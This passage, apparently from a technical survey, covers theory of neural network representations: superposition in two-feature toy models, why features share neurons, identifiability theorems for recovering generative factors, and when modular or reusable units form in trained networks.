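One option is to give the features opposite directions, W = (1, −1), with no bias. The hidden activation is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, each output is too small by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller value is 1/6, so the expected loss is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

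The other option is to store one feature exactly and always output the mean of the other, which is p/2. The loss is then the variance of the feature that isn't stored, p/3 − p²/4. Sharing has the lower loss if p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7, or about 0.57.

| p | Loss with opposite directions | Loss with one feature stored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
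| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

The readout needs to be nonlinear. At p = 0.1, the nonlinear readout leaves about 5% of each feature's variance unexplained, while the best linear readout of x₁ − x₂ leaves 50%, however rare the features are.

If the second feature is I times as important as the first, sharing the neuron beats storing only the first feature when p < 4I/(2 + 5I). For I = 0.1, the threshold is p < 0.16. For equally important features, making both weights slightly larger in magnitude than 1 and −1 raises the threshold from 0.571 to about 0.582.

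The distribution of the values also matters. Shi and colleagues consider two features that are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Storing them in opposite directions gives an expected loss of 2p². Storing only one and outputting 0 for the other gives a loss of p, so sharing is better when p is below ½. If the network instead outputs the missing feature's mean, the loss from storing only one falls to p − p², and sharing is better only when p is below ⅓.

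Removing the bias b allows another solution. The network can no longer output a constant for a missing feature, so storing only one feature gives a loss of p/3. But if both features have the same direction, with weights of 1/√2, both outputs equal the average of x₁ and x₂, and the loss is again p/3 − p²/4. In a comment published with the toy model, Tom McGrath solved the bias-free case exactly and found such a "confused feature" solution when both features were common and important.

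*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), by Scherlis and colleagues, derives a more general condition for a related quadratic model. For independent features with mean zero, those of intermediate importance can share dimensions in the best solution if their kurtosis is above 3. Below 3, in the regime they analyze, each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. Heavy tails raise kurtosis, and rare activity is just one way to produce them. A feature that is active with probability p and uniform between −1 and 1 when active has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), so sharing requires p < 0.6.

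### Features that occur together

Assuming that features are independent is unrealistic for text, where many occur together. In the two-feature calculation, opposite directions cause no error if the features are never active together, but the loss is p/3 if they are always active together with independent values. In that case, giving both features the same direction, with weights of 1/√2, reduces the loss to p/12. For p < 1, this is also less than the loss from storing one feature exactly.

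Elhage and colleagues found matching arrangements in their trained networks. Features that tended to occur together were at right angles when there was enough room and side by side when there was less. When there was very little room, the network merged them into their common direction, (a + b)/√2, and dropped the difference between them. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

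Prieto and co-workers (2026) study cases in which overlap between correlated features helps the network reconstruct them. Shi and colleagues report that, with few dimensions or with weight decay, their models arrange features in clusters and cycles like those found in language models. Overlap therefore isn't always harmful. For example, if 100 features vary along only ten independent directions, a layer with ten dimensions can store them all, and a linear readout can recover each one exactly. Here the low-rank statistics of the data determine the arrangement, as they did for the circle of months, and the features don't have to be rare.

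### What training reaches

The two-feature calculation compares chosen solutions but doesn't show that gradient descent finds the better one. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The boundary between sharing and storing only one feature roughly matched the calculated boundary. McGrath's exact solution shows that a match isn't guaranteed, because the loss has two minima for some settings and gradient descent can be more likely to reach the worse one.

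During training, features sometimes jumped from one share of a dimension to another, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same time. McGrath suggested that these jumps could be moves between minima. For networks with two hidden dimensions, Chen and co-workers (2023) found that features arranged in regular polygons are stationary points of the loss and also shape the path of training. This resembles the saddle-to-saddle learning that Zhang and colleagues describe, but it is again a result about the toy model.

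Training can also make features share neurons even when the optimum doesn't require it. Lecomte and co-workers (2024) studied networks with at least as many neurons as features. According to Shi and colleagues, random initial weights can draw several features to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparsity can keep them there. Lecomte and co-workers establish this mechanism in simplified settings and observe it in trained models.

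If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron on average, and the chance of no pair sharing one would be below 1%. To keep the expected number of shared pairs constant, the number of neurons would have to grow with the square of the number of features.

Once two features share a neuron, training may not separate them. If they have opposite signs and rarely occur together, the ReLU removes almost all the error caused by sharing. A penalty on absolute values can even hinder moving one of them to a free neuron. Suppose a feature's squared weights must add up to 1. The sum of its absolute weights is then 1 when a single neuron represents it, but rises to 1.41 halfway through a move to another.

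Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example in which training stays stuck with two features sharing one neuron, even though a better solution exists. Their network has two features and two hidden neurons, and only the neuron with the larger activation affects the output. One neuron responds to both features and outputs (½, ½) for each, while the other never responds. The loss is 1, although using both neurons could reduce it to 0. The gradient is zero, and small changes to the unused neuron have no effect because the other neuron's activation is still larger. However, this example describes the auxiliary networks that researchers train to extract features from other networks. In ordinary hidden layers, the output doesn't usually depend on only the most active neuron.

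These accounts lead to different predictions about width. If a layer shares neurons because it has too few dimensions, making it wide enough should remove the need to share. If the sharing comes from the initial weights, extra width reduces it only slowly, and a different initialization or training method might work better. In another comment on the toy model, Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer reported that changing the training and initialization could give every neuron in their toy models a single feature, seemingly without reducing performance, at least in some limits.

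### Why most neurons are inactive

Most neurons in a ReLU layer are often inactive, even when the loss doesn't reward inactivity. Superposition assumes that features are sparse, but it doesn't explain why neurons are inactive. A 2022 paper on "lazy neurons" by Li, You and co-workers gives one explanation, based on the gradient at the start of training.

Suppose that a layer has activations aᵢ and the network's output is the sum of vᵢaᵢ, where the outgoing weights vᵢ are random with mean zero. With half the squared error as the loss and a correct output y, the gradient with respect to aᵢ is

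vᵢ²aᵢ + vᵢ(the sum of the other terms vⱼaⱼ − y).

The second part averages to zero over the random weights, because vᵢ is independent of everything in the bracket. The first part is positive for every active neuron, so gradient descent lowers their activations on average. Inactive ReLU neurons receive no gradient from that input, so it doesn't raise their activations to compensate. The argument also works for cross-entropy, because a neuron that raises a class's score also raises its predicted probability, and the gradient of the loss then opposes that increase.

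However, the average push is weak compared with the random part. Suppose there are 100 neurons, half with an activation of 1, with outgoing weights of typical size 0.1 and y = 1. The average downward push on an active neuron is 0.01, while the random part has a typical size of about 0.12 and is almost as likely to point up as down. The argument also assumes that the outgoing weights are independent of the correct outputs. Training starts to break this assumption at the first step, because it adjusts those weights to fit the outputs. The result is a tendency at initialization, and it doesn't predict what share of neurons will be active at the end of training.

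Peng and co-workers (2023) instead assume that training ends at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Large step sizes are one reason to expect this, since gradient descent is unstable where the loss curves too sharply. A simple case shows how flatness could favour inactive neurons. For a network with one output that fits its data perfectly, the curvature of the loss along a weight is the average squared derivative of the output with respect to that weight. On an input x, an active ReLU neuron with outgoing weight v and activation a adds v²|x|² to the total curvature through its incoming weights and a² through its outgoing weight, while an inactive neuron adds nothing. If the outgoing weights all keep the same size, the curvature from the incoming weights is proportional to the number of active neurons.

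The conclusion changes if the outgoing weights can adjust. An active neuron's curvature, v²|x|² + a², is at least 2|x||va|, where |va| is the size of its contribution to the output. One neuron that contributes 1 has a minimum curvature of 2|x|, and ten neurons that contribute 0.1 each have the same minimum in total. But two neurons that contribute 3 and −2 have a total curvature of at least 10|x|, although their contributions also sum to 1. So in this simple case, flatness alone favours removing neurons that cancel each other out, but it favours having few active neurons only under a further assumption about the sizes of the weights.

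Neither explanation requires the data to consist of sparse features. The gradient argument would apply even to random labels, as long as they are independent of the initial outgoing weights. A layer in which most neurons are inactive is therefore weak evidence that the data have the sparse features the superposition model assumes.

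## Theorems on recovering the factors behind the data

The superposition model takes the list of features as given, but a real network receives only inputs, which some unknown process produced from underlying factors. Those factors are identifiable if every best solution to the training problem recovers them, up to stated ambiguities such as their order or scale. An identifiability theorem is a proof of this for a particular training objective, under an assumption about how the factors produce the data.

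### Why inputs alone are not enough

Suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each follow a standard Gaussian (a bell curve), and a generator g turns them into inputs x = g(z₁, z₂). The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², so rotating the factors doesn't change it. The rotated factors a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are therefore also independent standard Gaussians. A second generator that rotates a and b back and then applies g would produce exactly the same distribution of inputs. If z₁ is an object's size and z₂ its brightness, no amount of data can show that size and brightness are the real factors and a and b are not. The rotation symmetry of linear networks was a property of training, and Adam could break that symmetry. Here the symmetry is in the data, so a network with a privileged basis might settle on one pair of axes, but the inputs would not show whether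 it was the right pair.

Non-Gaussian distributions can reveal the axes. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, their possible values fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns it into a diamond. When the rotated coordinate a has its largest value, √2, the other coordinate b must be 0, so a and b are not independent. If the inputs are linear mixtures of the factors, a learner can therefore search for directions along which the data's coordinates are independent. This method is called independent component analysis (ICA), and Comon showed in 1994 that it recovers non-Gaussian factors up to order, sign and scale.

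When the generator is nonlinear, independence again fails to identify the factors. One can convert each uniform factor to the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the pair by 45°, and convert back. For example, factors at the 90th and 50th percentiles become Gaussian values of 1.28 and 0, which rotate to 0.91 and 0.91, so both new factors are at the 82nd percentile. The new factors are still uniform and independent, but each depends on both of the old ones.

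*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations preserve the distribution while making every new factor depend on every old one. A representation that is disentangled for one set of factors is therefore entangled for the other, and both sets fit the inputs equally well. A suitable method may still succeed in practice by exploiting structure in real data, but it then relies on assumptions about both the model and the data.

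The same paper tested six methods said to disentangle factors without labels. All were variational autoencoders, networks that compress each image into a few noisy numbers and reconstruct the image from them, with penalties meant to keep those numbers independent. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets with known factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. No label-free measure reliably identified the good runs. Settings chosen by their score on one dataset and metric did at least as well as randomly chosen settings in only 54.9% of trials with another dataset and metric. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*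 (2020), adds that different metrics don't always rate the same representations as disentangled.

Later theorems avoid the impossibility result by adding information or restricting the factors:

| Added structure | Ambiguity that remains |
|---|---|
| Class labels | An invertible linear map |
| Pairs of related inputs | A rotation or reflection, and overall scale |
| At least as many tasks as factors | A linear map |
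| Tasks that each use few factors | Order and scale |
| Sparse, non-negative factors and low activity | Order and scale |

### Class labels

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) studies ordinary classification. It assumes that the factors form a unit vector z and that each class c has a central unit vector v_c. Within a class, z has a density proportional to e^(κ v_c·z), roughly a bell curve wrapped around a sphere, and larger κ means tighter classes. It also assumes that all classes are equally common and that the generator never maps two different z to the same input.

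Let h(z) be the network's last hidden activations and w_c its output weights for class c. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted class probabilities equal the true ones. The logarithm of the ratio between two predicted probabilities is (w_a − w_b)·h(z), and Bayes' rule gives the true value, so at the optimum

(w_a − w_b)·h(z) = κ(v_a − v_b)·z

for every pair of classes. In two dimensions, three classes are enough. If their centres are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), comparing the first two classes with the third gives 2κz₁ and κ(z₁ + z₂) on the right. These are two independent linear equations for the two entries of h(z), so h(z) must be a linear function of z. The general proof needs enough classes for the differences between their centres to span the whole space.

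The linear map can be any invertible one, because the output weights can compensate for it. The theorem therefore predicts that each factor has a direction in the last layer, as linear representability requires, but not that each factor has its own neuron. Much of the conclusion is built into the premise, because the assumed distribution makes the true log-odds linear in the factors, and the network's log-odds are linear in its last layer. If the factors affected the true log-odds nonlinearly, equating the true log-odds with the network's would make the last layer a nonlinear function of the factors.

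The theorem is consistent with neural collapse, in which all examples of a class have the same activations, because the two apply to different kinds of data. In the theorem, the classes overlap, so the correct probabilities vary within a class and the network must retain information about z to output them. This requirement does not apply to a network that can fit every label in a finite training set with near certainty.

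Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew factors around random class centres, passed them through a fixed invertible network to produce the inputs, and trained a second network to classify those inputs. They then measured how much of the variance in the true factors a linear function of the learned activations could predict on held-out data. The baseline had five dimensions, 100 classes and κ = 10, and each of the other rows changes one setting:

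| Setting | Variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.8% |
| 10 dimensions | 97.2% |
| 20 dimensions | 82.1% |
| 10 classes | 97.5% |
| 10,000 classes | 99.8% |
| κ = 50 (tighter classes) | 65.5% |
| Gaussian spread within classes | 99.6% |
| Laplace spread within classes | 85.4% |

The rows for 20 dimensions and κ = 50 satisfy the theorem's assumptions about the data, so at the optimum both scores would be 100%. The shortfall must come from things the theorem leaves out, such as finite data and imperfect training. For κ = 50, one likely cause is that the loss barely depends on whether the network satisfies the equation used in the proof. Near the centre of one class, the true log-odds of a class at right angles to it are about −50. A network that gives −30 assigns that class a probability of about 10⁻¹³, which hardly changes the loss, although the activations may be far from linear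 in z. The data in the Gaussian row violate the stated assumptions, but the scores are still high, perhaps because Gaussians with equal covariance also have linear log-odds.

On rendered images, a network trained only to recognize an object's category also represented other factors. In the 3D Shapes dataset, the correlation between an object's true size and the best linear prediction of it rose from 0.21 with raw pixels to 0.99 with the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18. In dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes, the correlation for position was already 0.92 with raw pixels, so training explains less of the result there. Reizinger and colleagues left out periodic factors such as orientation, because angles form a circle, which doesn't fit the assumed geometry.

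### Pairs of related inputs

Contrastive learning trains a network, without labels, to give similar activations to two related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, and different activations to unrelated ones. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) assume that the factors are uniformly distributed on a sphere and that, if an input has factors z, a related input has factors z′ with density proportional to e^(κ z·z′). They also assume an unlimited number of unrelated examples for comparison.

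The best network must then reproduce the true probability of every pair, which means h(z)·h(z′) is proportional to z·z′. A map that preserves all dot products up to scale also preserves angles, so it can only rotate, reflect and rescale the sphere. This conclusion is stronger than the one for class labels, because the map can't stretch some factors more than others.

Removing the rotation as well requires a distribution of pairs that changes when the axes rotate. Suppose that the factors fill a box and the probability of a pair depends on the sum of the absolute changes in its factors. Like the penalty on absolute activations, this sum changes if the axes rotate. If the training loss measures distance in the same way, Zimmermann and colleagues show that only the order and signs of the factors remain ambiguous. These assumptions are demanding for photographs because they imply that all factors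 vary in similar ways between related inputs, whereas cropping a picture of a dog moves the dog but doesn't change its breed. Zimmermann and colleagues report that they still recovered the factors up to a linear map in experiments that severely violated the assumptions.

### Several tasks that share factors

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) gives a theory of a system that answers many yes-or-no questions at once. Each question is about which side of a flat boundary the factors lie on, and the system receives repeated noisy observations of the factors through a fixed nonlinear map. If its answers are the correct probabilities, each one determines how far the estimated factors are from the boundary. With averaged noise of size 0.1, a probability of 0.84 puts them 0.1 beyond the boundary, and 0.98 puts them about 0.2 beyond it.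 The distances from two non-parallel boundaries therefore determine a point in the plane.

The theorem requires at least as many tasks as factors, with boundaries facing in enough different directions. It also requires noise, because otherwise every correct answer is exactly 0 or 1 and does not indicate the distance from the boundary. Under these conditions, the factors are approximately linear functions of the last hidden layer, but their directions are guaranteed to approach right angles to one another only when tasks greatly outnumber factors. A corollary allows imperfect answers if the errors on different tasks are independent and average to zero. The error in the recovered factors then shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks.

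Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on tasks with two factors. They fitted a linear readout on three quadrants of the factor plane and tested it on the fourth. The median r² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when the readout was fitted on all four. Because of the noise, even a perfect system would score below 1, and the best networks came close to that limit. Most individual units still responded to both factors. Recovery was poor when there were fewer tasks than factors. The experiments in *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) also suggest that training one shared network on several tasks encourages disentanglement.

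Tasks can identify individual factors if each task depends on only a few of them. Suppose that one task requires z₁ and another z₂. A network with the features z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ can do both tasks perfectly, but it needs two features for each, while a network with z₁ and z₂ as separate features needs only one. Counting the features each task uses can therefore distinguish the two networks even though they are equally accurate. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with infinitely many sufficiently varied tasks, the best representation recovers every factor up to order and scale if no task may use more features than the number of factors it depends on. The factors don't have to be independent, but if two of them always appeared in the same tasks, mixing them would not increase the count, so the count couldn't separate them.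 Ordinary training doesn't impose this limit on features, and the paper had to introduce a special training procedure to approximate it.

### Sparse factors

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when classification recovers single factors. They first show that if the labels depend on n′ independent directions in the space of factors, a layer with at least n′ neurons represents those directions linearly at the optimum. With fewer neurons, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In simulations with n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders fitted better than linear ones with two, four and six neurons, and both fitted almost perfectly with eight and ten.

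To go from directions to neurons, Zhou and Klindt assume non-negative factors that follow exponential distributions within each class, exactly as many neurons as factors, and non-negative activations. Among the solutions with the lowest loss and a fixed variance for each neuron, they select the one with the smallest average squared activation. For example, if two independent factors z₁ and z₂ each have mean 1 and variance 1, a neuron that represents z₁ has an average squared activation of 2. A neuron that represents (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same variance but a mean of 1.41, so its average square is 3. The difference (z₁ − z₂)/√2 would have an average square of only 1, but it is negative half the time, and activations can't be negative. So each neuron in the selected solution represents one factor, up to order and scale.

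In simulations, networks with ReLU outputs slowly reached this arrangement when the factors were sparse and non-negative. Networks without the ReLU, or trained on data whose factors lay on a sphere, recovered the factors linearly, but their individual neurons still mixed factors.

A layer can also determine more factors than it has neurons, if few are active at once. The three directions at 120° from the superposition model are enough to identify any single active factor, but not two, because activating the first two equally gives the same result as activating the third negatively. Zhou and Klindt prove that a classifier preserves this kind of information when the labels depend on a compression of the factors that maps different, sufficiently sparse inputs to different outputs. The neurons still mix the factors, so a separate sparse decoding step has to extract them. When that step had to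 learn the directions itself, as a sparse autoencoder does, its average correlation with the true factors was about 0.86 for one active factor and lower for more.

### From the optimum to a training run

Except for the corollary on imperfect answers, these theorems describe exact global optima under an assumed data-generating process. They apply to networks trained by gradient descent only if training reaches the optimum, which Zhou and Klindt list as an assumption. The theorems therefore show only that a structure is optimal, the weakest kind of claim, and the κ = 50 experiment shows how far recovery can fall short even on data built to satisfy the premises. The premises are also hard to check on photographs or text. Reizinger and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and could read out most of the human-annotated properties better than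 chance. But they acknowledge that these properties are probably not the true factors, and some, such as brightness, could be read out even from untrained networks.

One reply is that separately trained networks often learn similar representations, which would be surprising if gradient descent usually stopped far from the optimum, at a place that depended on the random seed. According to Reizinger and colleagues, Roeder and co-workers proved in 2020 that the optimal representations for a broad class of objectives are linear transformations of one another, and found approximately this relationship in trained networks. Moschella and co-workers later found it across widely varying training conditions. Simon and colleagues count shared representations among the universal phenomena that a theory of deep learning should explain.

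Agreement between networks is weaker than recovery of the factors. Roeder's theorem compares learned representations only with each other, and two networks with similar architectures and data can distort the factors in the same way. The theorem also allows any linear map between the representations, so two networks can agree even if one has a separate neuron for each factor and the other mixes them all.

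## When separate modules and reusable parts form

Two networks that represent the same factors can still organize their units differently. One may have a separate group of units for each task, while the other uses the same units for several tasks. In linear networks, gradient descent learns strong correlations before weak ones, and a similar difference in learning speed can determine which arrangement forms.

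### A race between pathways

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies gated deep linear networks, in which switches called gates open some connections and close others for each input. The open connections compute a linear function, but different inputs open different connections, so the whole network can solve nonlinear tasks such as XOR. The experimenter sets the gates by hand, and training changes only the weights. A pathway, a chain of connections from input to output, learns only from the inputs that open it.

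Their main example resembles translation between M languages. The network has M input domains and M output domains, and each of the M² tasks takes an item from one input domain and reports its properties in one output domain. A network could give each task its own pathway or send several tasks through the same hidden layer, as if through a common intermediate language. Let P be the number of tasks that share a hidden layer. For whitened inputs, if a mode has strength a in the input and output layers and strength b in the hidden layer, then

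τ da/dt = (√P/M²) ab(s − a²b),  τ db/dt = (P/M²) a²(s − a²b).

Both layers learn faster as P grows, because more of the training examples pass through them. With M = 10, s = 1 and a starting strength of 0.01 in every layer, the times to half strength are:

| Tasks per hidden layer P | Time to half strength |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900τ |
| 4 | 3,900τ |
| 100 | 410τ |

If one network contains all these kinds of pathway, the shared ones fit the data first and leave almost no error for the others to learn from.

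Sharing also helps networks solve tasks that never occur in training. Once a network can map an input domain to the common hidden code, it can map that domain to any output domain it has learned to produce from the code. In simulations with ten domains, networks solved the untrained tasks reliably once training covered about 40% of the routes between domains. With fewer routes, the speed advantage of sharing was too small. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with transformed versions of CIFAR-10 (1,600 tasks) and MNIST (10,000 tasks). The initial weights had to be small. Networks with large initial weights learned all the trained routes but failed on the others, because their hidden layer kept a different random code for each input domain.

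The gates account for much of this result. For every example, they select the relevant input and output domain and block the others, so the network never has to learn where to send its signals. The race determines only the weights learned within that routing.

### Units that serve several contexts

In an ordinary ReLU network, each unit's gate depends on its weights and input. ReLU(w·x) equals w·x multiplied by a gate that is 1 when w·x is positive and 0 otherwise, so one could copy the gates of any trained ReLU network into a gated linear network. This only helps if the units fall into a few groups with the same gates. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis and colleagues found a task where the units form such groups.

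The network receives an item and one of three contexts, and has to output the item's properties. Some properties apply in every context and others in only one. After training, one group of units was active in every context, and each of the three other groups was active in two. No unit was specific to a single context. An engineer might instead have built one module for the shared properties and one for each context.

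A network wired in this way can still produce an output in one context only. For a property that applies in context 1, the contributions could be:

| Group active in | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contexts | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Contexts 1 and 2 | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 |
| Contexts 1 and 3 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| Contexts 2 and 3 | 0 | −⅔ | −⅔ |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each group makes errors that the other groups cancel, but a group active in two contexts learns from twice as many examples as a group active in one. Jarvis and colleagues simulated a gated network with one module per context, which learned more slowly than the ReLU network. The loss curve of the network with overlapping groups closely matched the ReLU network's. They also prove that, among the gates a ReLU network with one hidden layer could implement on this task, only the overlapping groups' gates reproduce the ReLU network's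 loss curve, although the last step of the proof compares two remaining candidates by simulation.

The overlap increased with four and five contexts. In general, C contexts produced C groups, each inactive in only one context. Adding a second hidden layer made more complicated gates possible, but the network used its first layer linearly and formed similar groups in the second.

In a smaller test, four points formed an XOR pattern in two dimensions, and a gap of 2Δ in a third dimension separated the two classes. A flat boundary solves this task for any positive Δ. But below Δ ≈ 0.82 the ReLU network learned the XOR solution, with a different gate for each point, again because that solution was faster to learn. Gradient descent from small weights therefore doesn't always lead to the solution that looks simplest to a person.

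The units in these networks form well-defined groups, but the networks would score badly on a test for context-specific units. The analysis depends on a task with few groups. Jarvis and colleagues point out that if a ReLU network needed thousands of different gate patterns, the gated network would be as hard to interpret as the original.

### When separate codes are cheaper

Since the race favours sharing, something else must explain why networks sometimes give each factor its own units. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives one explanation from two constraints. Activations cannot be negative, and the objective penalizes the average squared activation along with the squared weights. These constraints come from neuroscience, where the first reflects firing rates and the second energy use. ReLU and weight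 decay are rough equivalents in artificial networks.

A unit that responds to two factors might have activation s₁ + s₂ + b. The offset b has to be large enough to keep the activation from falling below zero, but a larger offset uses more energy. If s₁ and s₂ can be −1 at the same time, b must be at least 2. If that combination never occurs, a smaller b may be enough.

Three small datasets show how this affects the cost. Both factors have mean zero in all of them.

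- In the first, (s₁, s₂) takes the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often.
- The second lacks the corner (−1, −1). The values (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) each have probability 25%, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have 12.5% each. The factors are still uncorrelated.
- The third has all four corners, but the factors agree 80% of the time, so their correlation is 0.6.

The mixed unit's penalty is b² plus the variance of s₁ + s₂. The alternative is two units, s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1.

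| Dataset | Smallest b for the mixed unit | Cost of the mixed unit | Cost of two separate units |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corners, independent | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| One corner missing, uncorrelated | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| All corners, correlated | 2 | 7.2 | 4 |

Removing one corner makes mixing cheaper, while a strong correlation does not. (In the third dataset a unit for s₁ − s₂ would cost 4.8, which is also more than 4.) A single mixed unit can't represent both factors, so a real comparison has to include the other units in the layer. Dorrell and colleagues do this for a linear layer from which another linear layer must recover the factors exactly. After subtracting the means, and choosing each factor's sign so that its minimum is no farther from zero than its maximum, the best solution has at most one factor per unit if and only if

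(min w·s)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

for every weighted combination w of two or more factors. The first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different factors, and ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ is their average product. For w = (1, 1) the left side is 4, 1 and 5.2 in the three datasets and the right side is always 2, so only the second dataset calls for mixed units. If every pair of factors can reach all combinations of its extreme values, the condition always holds.

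The theorem covers optimal solutions of a linear problem, but trained nonlinear networks followed the same pattern. In one experiment, a ReLU network had to report which of nine regions of an image contained a single bright pixel, and the pixel's position within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, separate units represented the region and the position. Units mixed the two factors when corner combinations were removed from the training data, but not when combinations along the diagonal were removed. Correlations that left the corners in place disrupted the separation less than missing corners did. Without the constraints, units mixed the factors even when the factors were independent, so gradient descent and independent factors were not enough to produce separate units.

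The same condition applies to recurrent networks that produce two waves. If one wave has twice the frequency of the other, the faster wave is at its minimum only when the slower one is at zero. Two corners are therefore missing, those where the faster wave is at its minimum and the slower one is at its maximum or minimum, and the network mixes the two waves in the same units. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come close to every combination of values, and they get separate units.

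Because the theorem requires exact recovery, a corner that occurs once in a million examples counts as much as a common one. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the best code ignored very rare points. For real data, whether separate modules form therefore depends on how heavily the loss penalizes errors in unusual cases.

### Learning parts from some of their combinations

A missing corner also tests compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa and colleagues tested this in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each image showed one object whose shape, colour and size each had two possible values. The models trained on four of the eight combinations: a reference object and the three objects that differ from it in one attribute. They then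 had to generate the other four.

The new combinations appeared in an order that followed the structure of the data, starting with those closest to the training examples. The ability to combine attributes also seemed to arrive suddenly, because an image counts as correct only if every attribute is right. If a model gets each of three independent attributes right half the time, only 12.5% of its images are fully correct. At 90% per attribute, the figure is 73%. Smooth progress on each attribute can therefore produce a sharp rise in the success rate.

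*Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally* (Schug and colleagues, 2023) studies a teacher that builds a small network for each task by adding up modules from a fixed set. The student is a hypernetwork, a network that produces another network's weights, and it learns from the teacher's answers. The paper proves that the student can recover the modules, up to a linear transformation, without seeing every combination, but the training tasks have to link the modules. If modules 1 and 2 occur only with each other, and so do modules 3 and 4, the data don't determine how the student's versions of 1 and 3 fit together. A chain of 15 pairs is enough to link 16 modules, out of 120 possible pairs. Because the student's architecture already adds up modules, the result doesn't explain how an ordinary network would come to do so.

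Cagnetta and colleagues introduced the best-known controlled dataset for hierarchies, the Random Hierarchy Model, in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). A class label produces a short string of symbols, each symbol produces another string, and so on for L levels. Fixed random rules give every symbol m alternative strings, which act as synonyms. The network receives only the bottom level as input and must predict the class.

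Suppose there are eight classes, each symbol produces two symbols, m = 4 and L = 3. Each input then has eight symbols, and there are 8 × 4⁷ = 131,072 possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the number of examples deep networks need is on the order of the number of classes times m^L, which is 512 here. For shallow networks, the number grows exponentially with input length.

Deep networks can learn from so few examples because synonyms have the same statistical relation to the class. If two pairs of bottom-level symbols come from the same higher symbol, exchanging them never changes the label, so both pairs have the same correlation with any given class. Once there are enough examples to measure these correlations, a network can give both pairs the same internal representation, which leaves a problem with one fewer level. Cagnetta and colleagues observed that trained networks become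 insensitive to such exchanges at about this number of examples. The hierarchy in the representation therefore comes from the hierarchy in the data, provided that the network has enough layers to follow it and that the lower levels correlate with the label, which they do not in a parity.

### One image, two networks

In the experiments described so far, the data or the objective rewarded reuse or separation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines a case where gradient descent produced neither. It uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of 15. Each picture comes from a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour. An evolutionary algorithm changed the weights and gradually added units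 and connections.

One of these pictures is a nearly symmetric skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that produces it to an ordinary layered one, gave a copy new random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks' outputs looked identical. Because the only inputs are the pixel coordinates, one can also display each hidden unit's activity as a picture.

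The evolved network was symmetric from an early layer on and contained only 24 distinct activity patterns. Some of its units corresponded to the mouth or the eyes, and changing a single weight could widen the mouth or close one eye. In the trained network, the hidden units formed an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing any one weight distorted the whole picture. ReLU networks gave similar results. To check whether the trained network's features were merely rotated, Kumar and colleagues also looked at its principal components and moved the weights in random directions, but found no hidden order.

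A representation is fractured when separate pieces of it do the same job, and entangled when those pieces interfere with unrelated ones. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that networks trained towards a fixed objective, including large ones, tend to develop representations with both problems.

Picbreeder networks and networks trained by gradient descent differ in much more than the training rule. Picbreeder networks started small and grew, and their ancestors were symmetric long before they resembled a skull. The search was also guided by people, who tend to like symmetry. Kumar and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that separates some of these causes. When the same evolutionary algorithm had to match a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, without human guidance, it produced far larger networks than the originals. So the fixed target may matter more than gradient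 descent.

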